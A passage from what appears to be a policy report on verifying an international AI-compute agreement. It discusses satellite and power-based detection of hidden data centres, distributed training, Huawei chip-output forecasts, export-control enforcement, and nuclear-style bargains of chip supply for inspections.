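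Electricity records could reveal a data centre in a building that looks ordinary from above, because data centres draw a lot of power day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An owner could also avoid the records by generating power on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, points out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a government could probably find a discreet source.

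The people who know about a secret data centre are harder to disguise than the building. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six main layers of verification, and satellite images only as a supplement. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so states could start them quickly. Their success would depend on how many people know the secret, and on how loyal and how good at lying those people are. Intelligence agencies don't need the suspected state's permission, but their evidence may not persuade anyone else. China and the United States, for example, would not accept the word of each other's spies about a suspicious warehouse. A right to inspect the warehouse would let both sides check whether the tip was true.

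### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how easily a searcher could recognise data centres of different sizes whose owners made no effort to hide them.

| Size | Power | What it looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | A fairly small building with unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | A hotel, hospital or supermarket with ordinary chillers |
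| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with common air-conditioning units |

A data centre with 10,000 H100s stands out because it needs a cooling tower, which is rare for a building its size. The chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A data centre with 1,000 H100s doesn't need a cooling tower, and one with 100 can use the same kind of air conditioning as 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

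A test also gives the 10 MW figure some support. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed the four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies might find smaller sites.

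Inspectors also need to know how often such a program mistakes other buildings for data centres. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, inspectors searching a country with a million candidate buildings would have a thousand false leads.

Some large data centres are also less conspicuous than the table suggests. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Researchers found some of these buildings in Mississippi because they resembled another Amazon site in Indiana, but a secret data centre wouldn't have to follow a company's usual design.

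The detection limit depends on power use, so more computing can go undetected as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW building could hold the equivalent of about 41,000 H100s after three years. Inspectors would then need to find buildings of about 2.4 MW to detect the computing capacity that 10 MW of H100s provides now.

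### Owners who try to hide

All of these estimates get worse if the owner hides the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden data centres of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out with full confidence, although they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They warn that the effects of deliberate concealment are very uncertain.

One of the more unusual hiding places is the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a site of 100,000 H100e in 75 to 100 steel pods, drawing 150 to 200 MW. At a depth of 35 metres, ordinary coastal currents would spread the heat so well that satellites probably couldn't detect it. A listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 km, which usually means inside the state's territorial waters. Even at that range, the site's electrical hum would sound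 much like that of a wind farm or a pumping station.

Building the underwater site would be much more conspicuous. Submarine builders are best able to make the pods, but only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cable. Repairs would also be difficult, because many common faults need someone to unplug a cable or clean a connector. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it much easier to put the chips in a mine or an ordinary industrial building.

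Inspectors might still spot a land site during construction from the trucks, cleared ground and new power lines. If the state finished building before the agreement began, they could check older satellite images. Epoch AI already uses free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite to work out when builders cleared land and put on roofs. Such images would help less if the state put the chips in an existing factory with a large electricity supply.

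### Training across many small sites

A state could spread its hidden chips across several sites and still use them to train one model. In one common form of distributed training, each site keeps a copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites regularly share and combine the changes to their copies, so every copy learns from all the data. If they do this less often, they can use slower connections, though training may become less efficient. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres, using its own fast network. When Scher and Thiergart reviewed the subject, the evidence for training over slower connections came mainly from small experiments, but they expected the method to work at large scale.

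They give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres. Each would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. That is below the level that Clymer's program could reliably recognise. They suggest that a government willing to break an agreement could easily afford to pay 30 per cent more to train this way. If the 30 per cent were extra time instead of extra money, 100,000 H100s would need about 380 days to complete 10²⁷ FLOP, up from 290.

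Splitting up the chips also creates new risks for a government that is cheating. Twenty sites need more guards, technicians and deliveries than one, and inspectors need to find only one site to have evidence of a violation. If each site had a 5 per cent chance of discovery, independent of the others, inspectors would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one. The sites also have to exchange data over outside lines, while most of a single cluster's traffic stays in the building. Encryption would hide the content of that data but not the volume, although a government could use its own cables.

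### Whether to look for chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that an agreement should concentrate on tracking chips because a government could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 of them. They add that most data centres have nothing to do with AI, and cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than 20 per cent of data-centre power. That share has probably risen since, but inspectors who visited every large data centre would still waste much of their time, and would have to ask to enter some that run classified government networks. Chips are closer to what the agreement restricts, and fewer than 20 factories make them.

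This argument works well for chips that have not yet left the factory. But chips that went missing from the records years ago, such as smuggled ones, can be tracked only if someone knows where to start. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as the limit on training falls. They warn that if it fails, inspectors will be monitoring only the chips that owners choose to show them.

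That is a little too pessimistic, because chip accounts still limit how many chips could be missing. Scher and Thiergart recommend watching data-centre construction as well as chips, though they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

### Combining the two methods

Supply accounts limit the total number of hidden chips, and site searches limit how many a cheat can safely keep together. The fewest sites a cheat would need is

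hidden sites = chips needed ÷ largest number of chips that could escape notice in one place

Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of unexplained H100e at roughly a million. The table shows how many sites would hold all of them, and how many sites a cheat would need for a single 90-day run of each size.

| Largest site that escapes notice | Sites for all 1 million H100e | Sites for 10²⁷ FLOP | Sites for 10²⁵ FLOP | Sites for 10²⁴ FLOP |
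|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | 100 | 33 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1,000 | 325 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 H100e | 10,000 | 3,250 | 33 | 4 |

If satellites reliably found every site above 1,000 H100e, a cheat would have to spread a run of 10²⁷ FLOP across 325 sites. If each site had only a 1 per cent chance of being discovered by other means, such as an informant or an electricity bill, inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Using fewer, larger sites might not help. With 33 sites of about 10,000 H100e, each with a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 97 per cent.

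These probabilities are invented, and the calculation treats each discovery as independent. One informant with a list of addresses could expose every site, while a government that hid all the sites on military bases might protect them equally well. But the calculation shows why even weak detection methods are useful against a very large run.

They are much less useful against a small run. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only four sites of 1,000 H100e. If inspectors had the same 1 per cent chance of finding each site, they would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would fit in four containers.

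Better accounting of chips would help most against the largest runs. If inspectors traced 90% of the one million unexplained H100e, a cheat who controlled all the remaining 100,000 would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, instead of 29. Inspectors would then have ten times as long to find a site, receive a tip or notice an odd purchase. To prevent a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP this way, they would have to account for all but about one in 3,000 of the unexplained chips.

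## Testing what remains if chip supply spreads

Inspectors can use chip accounts to limit what a cheater could hide only if they know of every plant that makes AI chips and can enter it. Most of those plants now belong to TSMC and three memory makers. But Huawei already gets AI chips from Chinese factories, and other Chinese companies are working on memory and chipmaking machines. An agreement signed in 2027 would still have to work in 2030, when supply may be less concentrated.

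### Three ways for supply to spread

More companies could design AI chips and have TSMC make them. In a 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will fall from 52 per cent in 2026 to 44 per cent in 2027. These figures are doubtful, since Epoch AI's component data put Nvidia's share at over 75 per cent at the end of 2025, but a shift towards other designers is plausible. Inspectors would still visit the same plants, but they would have to recognise more designs and vet more customers. TSMC could still refuse buyers, though Nvidia would have less power to do so.

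TSMC's competitors could also build more factories in countries friendly to the United States. According to a count Ansari cites, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. If that number doubled to 48, visiting every plant weekly would take about 2,500 visits a year, fewer than the IAEA makes. The accounts might become more reliable, because different companies would do the fabrication and the packaging. But refusing supply would get harder, because more governments would have to agree. Patel and colleagues report that when the United States tightens its controls on chipmaking machines, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all. Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of equipment.

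China's own supply chain is a more serious problem for a verifier. SMIC makes the logic dies, CXMT and the smaller XMC are starting to make HBM, and firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian package the chips. No foreign government can order these companies to disclose their records or stop production. Inspectors could still count the chips if China let them in, but other states could withhold only the machines, parts and software that China still imports.

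### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch based this on how many chips Huawei's sources of memory could support.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
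| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI gives only the total in H100-equivalents (H100e). The split follows from the 950 chips' rated speed, which is about half that of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic.

The stockpile estimate starts from the 13 million foreign HBM stacks that China bought before the American controls began. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910C uses eight stacks, but if a fifth of chips fail in packaging, each working chip takes ten. Huawei's 610,000 earlier 910Cs would have taken 6.1 million stacks. Its 300,000 older 910Bs, which have half as much memory, would have taken another 1.5 million. That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 chips. Smuggled memory accounts for the other 150,000 chips.

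The smuggling figures are much weaker. To estimate how much HBM was smuggled, Epoch AI took the unusually high revenue of two distributors accused of smuggling it, treated that revenue as smuggling income, and divided it by an assumed price. It calls the result highly speculative. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is also uncertain, because it is a reported production target rather than a count. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, which supports the total but is also a projection.

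Half of these chips contain no HBM. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading models. Huawei instead designed the 950PR for work that needs less memory speed, mainly reading users' prompts. An inspector who estimated Chinese output from HBM alone would miss 750,000 chips. Counting the slower memory would not help much either, because phones and laptops use similar memory. Inspectors would have to count logic dies, and an agreement would have to define AI chips by their circuits for multiplying matrices, whatever memory they use.

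### A small share can be a large number

Nvidia will sell an estimated 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, is under 4 per cent of that, which gives it little power in the world market. But that output is about 2.7 times what a 90-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs, and about 2,700 times what a 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs.

Epoch AI also projected what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It used SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025, and assumed that Huawei would get 65 per cent of that memory in 2028. The table converts the projections into training runs.

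| Huawei's output in one year | H100e | 90-day runs of 10²⁷ FLOP | Runs of 10²⁵ FLOP | Runs of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 0.4 | 37 | 370 |
| 2026, all memory | 880,000 | 2.7 | 270 | 2,700 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1 million | 3 | 310 | 3,100 |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | 34 | 3,400 | 34,000 |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12–18 million | 37–55 | 3,700–5,500 | 37,000–55,000 |

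Huawei's 2028 output would be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's that year, so Huawei could fall further behind Nvidia and still make more than enough chips to break a treaty. Epoch AI considers the smuggling case implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion. The 2030 case is a rough calculation that assumes Chinese memory makers expand faster than most analysts expect.

These runs may be harder to carry out than the table suggests. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and if its chips ran at 20 per cent of their rated speed instead of 40, the 2026 output would be enough for about 1.4 runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. The 950PR is also poorly suited to some kinds of training, and without it Huawei's 2026 output is about 500,000 H100e. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers,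 and went back to Nvidia chips. But these problems reduce the number of possible runs by a factor of two or three, which would make little difference under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Huawei also sells its chips in very large units. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links up to 8,192 chips, or about 4,100 H100e, which is more than enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 90 days. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has shipped over 1,000 smaller linked systems to more than 370 customers. The article doesn't give the number of chips in each system, so an inspector could not work out the total number of chips from the number of systems.

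### Forecasts of faster growth

Forecasts based on wafers predict higher Chinese output than Epoch AI's forecast, which is based on memory. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs (about 4 million H100e) in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the available logic dies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, SMIC aims to make 100,000 advanced wafers a month within about two years and 500,000 by 2030. Two dedicated Huawei plants could eventually exceed the current output of SMIC's comparable lines.

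Tom's Hardware also rates the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200. If each 950PR were worth at least one H100, Huawei's 2026 output would be at least 1.25 million H100e instead of 880,000. Epoch AI's conversion is better for a treaty because it compares the chips' rated speeds in the same kind of arithmetic.

The difference between the forecasts depends mostly on how quickly China can make HBM, and the evidence is mixed. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, although Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the supplier. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM therefore looks a little high, unless an unnamed plant is making the memory. The estimate also assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity only at the end of each year and that a finished chip takes another five months.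 Without those two assumptions, the 2026 figure would be four times as high.

Ordinary memory is a smaller obstacle than HBM. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT has begun mass production of a new generation of ordinary memory. Huawei has also brought its next training chip, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. Epoch AI found no sign in Huawei's plans that later chips would use ordinary memory, but Huawei could change those plans if HBM stayed scarce.

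Even if Huawei gets more memory, its chips will probably remain slow. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers and does 2.7 times as much computing with each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 Nvidia would have only 11 times as much memory but do nine times as much computing per gigabyte, so the gap would still be about 100 times. By then, controls on memory would limit Huawei less than they do now, and controls on the machines that print fine circuits would limit it more.

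*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, June 2026) used ASML's history to estimate when China could make such machines at commercial scale. It suggested the late 2030s as a starting point for EUV and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV, the older technology that SMIC uses to make 7-nanometre chips. A month later, ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that a state-backed Shanghai company was already mass-producing immersion DUV machines, and that SMIC, CXMT and another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, would receive the first ones in 2026.

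The report doesn't necessarily refute the forecast, which was about commercial scale. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, expects only limited deployment at first. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese production at five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130. Five machines a year would not replace imports, but they could equip a plant that never appeared in ASML's sales records.

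China is further behind in EUV. James reports that its prototype machine has not made any chips. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. A light source is only one part of the machine, and Jo (2026) is similarly cautious in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. SMIC will therefore probably be making 5- to 7-nanometre chips until at least 2030. These chips are good enough for large training runs if SMIC makes enough of them.

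### Enforcing controls on machines and software

How quickly China becomes independent also depends on whether other countries can keep chipmaking machines and design software from reaching it. Recent penalties show that American companies have broken export rules and that enforcement takes years.

The United States put SMIC on its list of restricted companies in December 2020. In 2021 and 2022 the American toolmaker Applied Materials sent SMIC ion implanters, machines that change the electrical properties of silicon, without the required licence. Freifeld and Ward of Reuters count 56 illegal shipments. The company sent the machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for exports worth $126 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to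 BIS* (2026). The company must also audit its compliance several times.

The fine may deter other companies, but by then SMIC had been able to use the machines for more than three years. Inspectors could use the company's shipping records to trace the 56 shipments if they also had the Korean subsidiary's records. A register of chipmaking machines should therefore record each transfer between branches of the same company.

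Design software is harder to track. The American company Cadence agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to supplying chip-design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university whose supercomputers are thought to support nuclear-weapons research. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold to the university under an alias. One sales manager told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". Cadence exported the tools at least 59 times, and university staff downloaded some of the software themselves.

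Cadence still had its own copy of the software after each download, so a stocktake would not have found anything missing. Controls on design software can make chips harder to develop, but they do little to help inspectors count them. The case was also slow, with the plea agreement coming ten years after the first illegal sales in 2015.

Such controls do not cover some important machines. Epoch AI found that China can still import most of the equipment for bonding chips on top of each other, a technique Huawei plans to use in its AI chips from 2030. At Besi, a leading maker of these machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Foreign governments therefore have little power over packaging in China, although it is a good place to count chips in Taiwan.

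The proposed MATCH Act would address a different gap by pressing American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. In July, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported significant opposition in the tech industry. By 9 December the act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on course to pass it within days. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the text was weaker than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that foreign companies can now sell to China.

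If the Act passes and allies comply, it could preserve the power to refuse supply for longer. It would not give inspectors the right to enter SMIC, and it might make China less willing to grant that right.

### Three scenarios to 2030

If Chinese plants stayed outside the agreement, inspectors could count the chips TSMC makes but would have only outside estimates of China's production. If Huawei made one million H100 equivalents a year from 2028, it would add 3 million by the end of 2030. If its output instead grew steadily to Epoch AI's optimistic figure, it would add between 16 and 23 million, about as much AI computing power as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

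No estimate with that much uncertainty could show that China was keeping to a limit. The range for 2030 alone spans 6 million H100e, enough for 18 runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors could still search for data centres, and Huawei's weaker chips would help them. Tom's Hardware reports that one of Huawei's large systems uses nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable ones, so hidden Ascend chips would need more electricity and cooling for the same work. But the inspectors would have to search for a very large unregistered stock. The United States would probably not sign an agreement that gave China an accurate count of American chips in return for a guess at the number of Chinese ones.

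**If China joins and admits inspectors**, they would use the same accounts of dies, memory and packages as at TSMC, but would have more companies to visit. The count would not depend on the power to refuse supply, so an honest China could make every part of its chips itself and still be easy enough to verify.

SMIC's low yields would make it somewhat easier to hide working chips. If half its dies worked and it reported only 45 per cent, it would hide a tenth of the good ones. At Huawei's 2026 output, that would be 88,000 H100e, enough for 27 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP but not for a 90-day run of 10²⁷. If output reached 15 million H100e in 2030, the same under-reporting would hide 1.5 million, enough for four 90-day runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors would have to retest rejected dies, as at TSMC, and retest more of them each year.

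Slow production makes it harder to match the number of chips started with the number finished. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. At 1.5 million chips a year, about a million would be partly finished at any time. If output doubled over a year, the plants would be starting about 60 per cent more chips than they were finishing, even if nobody was cheating, so inspectors would need to follow individual batches instead of just comparing totals.

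Inspectors would also have to know about every chip factory. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. While China still imports most of its chipmaking machines, foreign toolmakers' records would be a good way to look for undeclared factories. As Chinese toolmakers grow, inspectors would need access to their records as well.

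If China joined and later withdrew, inspectors would know how many chips it had on the day they left and roughly how many its plants could make. Other states would be in a much better position than if China had never joined. But China would still have the chips, and with 3 million H100e it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten days. Other states would have little time to respond unless the treaty required several months' notice of withdrawal and inspectors stayed until the notice period ended.

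The other states could stop selling China chips and parts, but this would work slowly even if China made none of its own. If a fifth of its chips failed each year, a stock of 3 million would take about ten years to fall below the 325,000 needed for a 90-day run. If Chinese plants kept making a million H100e a year, the stock would grow towards 5 million. A cut-off would therefore mostly punish a state that wanted to keep up with Nvidia's customers, and would have less effect on one that wanted to break the treaty only once.

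An agreement could reduce this danger by limiting how many AI chips its members may own or how fast they may add factories. China would probably accept such limits only if they applied to American companies too.

The scenarios separate what requires a few dominant suppliers from what requires only access:

| Task | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Counting new chips | Access to a manageable number of plants |
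| Comparing dies, memory and packages | Access, preferably to separate companies |
| Testing a random sample of registered chips | Access to data centres |
| Checking a state's declaration against foreign sales records | Concentration, because foreign firms must have supplied the chips |
| Estimating the output of a state that refuses inspections | Concentration, because the state must import some scarce part |
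| Cutting off a state that stays out or leaves | Concentration, and cooperation among the supplying governments |
| Putting monitoring hardware into an unwilling state's chips | Concentration |

### Whether the window is closing

Ansari argues that chip supply may become less concentrated before the hardware for a strict treaty is ready. He cites an estimate that enough chips with built-in counters and stronger security would be in use between late 2031 and 2034 if work had begun in April 2026. If China or others had built their own supply chains by then, nobody could make them adopt the hardware. Ansari calls this a window of opportunity and wants the research to start soon.

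There is little evidence on how fast chip supply is becoming less concentrated. Ansari describes the industry in 2023, and the assessments he cites disagree. One is that a self-sufficient Chinese industry is "years if not decades away", while another is that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Newer evidence mostly supports the first view for the most advanced chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, and commercial Chinese EUV machines may not arrive until after 2034.

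But a verifier has to worry about the number of chips as well as their quality. Between the start of 2028 and the end of 2030, before the earliest date for the verification hardware, China could add 3 to 23 million H100e without it. In that sense it is already too late to impose the hardware on China, because Huawei's 2026 output is enough for a training run at the highest limit anyone has proposed. This would be true even if TSMC kept its lead for another decade.

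But if China agreed to the hardware, Huawei could build it into Ascend chips whether or not TSMC still dominated the market. Each side would have to inspect the other's chips, which would require more trust and work than buying every chip from one foundry, but this arrangement would have no deadline.

Ansari's deadline also doesn't apply to registries and physical inspections, which need no new chips. The more urgent reason to start them is that every year of unmonitored production adds chips to the opening inventory. Chinese organizations also increasingly hold the records that inspectors would need to check China's inventory.

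## Trading access to chips for consent to inspection

Inspectors can enter a chip plant or data centre only if the government there lets them in. Countries that supply AI chips could sell them only to states that allow inspections. Nuclear suppliers have made similar bargains since the 1960s, with mixed results.

### What nuclear suppliers obtained

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, a state that gave up nuclear weapons and admitted inspectors could expect help with its reactors. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to exchanging equipment, materials and knowledge for it.

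India stayed outside the treaty, and in 1974 it tested a bomb using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. At first the group required safeguards only on the items its members exported. In 1992 it began requiring full-scope safeguards, which meant that a buyer had to open all its nuclear material to inspectors, including any it had produced itself, before it could receive a reactor or fuel.

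Chip suppliers would also have to choose between asking to inspect only the chips they sold and asking to inspect all of a buyer's AI chips. If they inspected only their own, China could show inspectors every Nvidia chip and train a forbidden model on Huawei chips. A full-scope rule would require China to declare the Huawei chips as well.

The United Arab Emirates accepted strict terms because it wanted nuclear reactors. Its agreement with the United States required it to bring the Additional Protocol into force and to give up fuel-making technologies that it could also use for weapons. These terms go beyond what American law requires, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

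India held out for much longer. It tested more bombs in 1998, and in the mid-2000s it ran its reactors well below capacity because it was short of uranium. In 2008 the United States persuaded the suppliers to exempt India from the full-scope rule, and in return India opened 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors. The pressure led to some inspection, but only 16 years after the group adopted the rule, and the suppliers had to drop their main demand. China's position is closer to India's than to the Emirates', because it already makes its own chips and has military uses for them.

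Suppliers also undercut each other. After joining the group in 2004, China built more reactors in Pakistan, which doesn't accept full-scope safeguards. China argued that an earlier contract covered the reactors. In July 2026 President Trump announced a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. The Arms Control Association (2026) disputes his administration's claim that the agreement meets the highest standard for non-proliferation.

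### A chip version of the bargain

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an International AI Agency that would check how each state regulates its largest training runs. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

Belfield expects the agreement to grow out of existing export controls, which Ansari notes he has called "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". Exporters would first give each chip an identity number and enter it in a registry. Later they would add custody records and random audits, then security features in the chips. Supply would not depend on the agency's safeguards until the last stage.

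Belfield has two good reasons to think chip suppliers could demand more from buyers than nuclear suppliers can. Each of the goods the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three, so chip buyers have fewer alternatives. States that want to compete at the frontier will also need many chips. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use tens of millions of H100-equivalents (H100e), far more than a state could smuggle. He acknowledges that his case would weaken if progress came to depend less on computing power.

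In return for chips, suppliers could ask a country to declare every AI chip within its borders, give inspectors access to its chip plants, and allow short-notice checks of a random sample of its chips. They could also deliver in instalments, sending each one only after inspectors had checked the previous one.

But instalments give suppliers less protection than they seem to. Suppose suppliers sent China 50,000 H200s a month. After a year China would have 600,000, enough for almost two 90-day runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. If it then expelled the inspectors, the suppliers could cancel the next 50,000 but couldn't take back the 600,000 already delivered. Nuclear suppliers keep more influence after a sale because a reactor needs new fuel every year or two, whereas a chip can run for years without anything more from its maker.

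Renting chips would solve part of this problem. If Chinese companies used chips in a third country over the internet, the supplier could cut them off within minutes, and inspectors could visit the data centre without entering China. But China would be unlikely to run its most sensitive work there.

### Washington's changing terms

The United States has already attached conditions to chip sales, but none would help a treaty inspector much. In 2025 it blocked sales of the H20 to China, then agreed to license them if Nvidia and AMD gave it 15 per cent of their revenue from the chips concerned, according to Digital Watch's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% share of China AI chip revenue*. On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the much faster H200 and a comparable AMD chip for a 25 per cent fee (JD Supra).

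The new policy took effect in January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The agency had refused such exports by default, but now it would review applications case by case. Chinese buyers needed procedures for screening their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the product's performance and security. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply. China could receive at most half the volume made for the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Updates License Review For Advanced Computing* (2026).

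These conditions would not reveal how many chips China already had, or let anyone into a Huawei plant. But the United States might have obtained some access for inspectors in exchange for the chips it was offering, if it had asked. By 11 May 2026 it had approved sales of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Those chips would have provided about as much computing power as Huawei's whole expected output for 2026.

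The government also has reasons to approve sales quickly. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). A treaty would therefore work better if an independent inspectorate decided whether a buyer had met the conditions.

In November the administration tightened its policy again by blocking Chinese companies' remote access to the latest chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older chips needed no further restrictions, but Congress wanted stricter controls. Senator Jim Banks had already put his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the final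 package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

A legal ban would make an American refusal to sell more believable, because a president couldn't drop it after one summit. But it would also make those chips harder to offer China as a reward. After so many changes in under two years, Chinese negotiators would have good reason to doubt that any promise of supply would last.

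### A buyer that turns the chips down

Beijing was slow to accept the H200. Before the new rule took effect in January, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In May Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said of its share of the Chinese market, "we have now dropped to zero." Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

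Huang's figure of zero was fair in May, but Nvidia sold some chips to China later in the year. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips, or roughly a ninth of the number Washington had approved by May. Nvidia then stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

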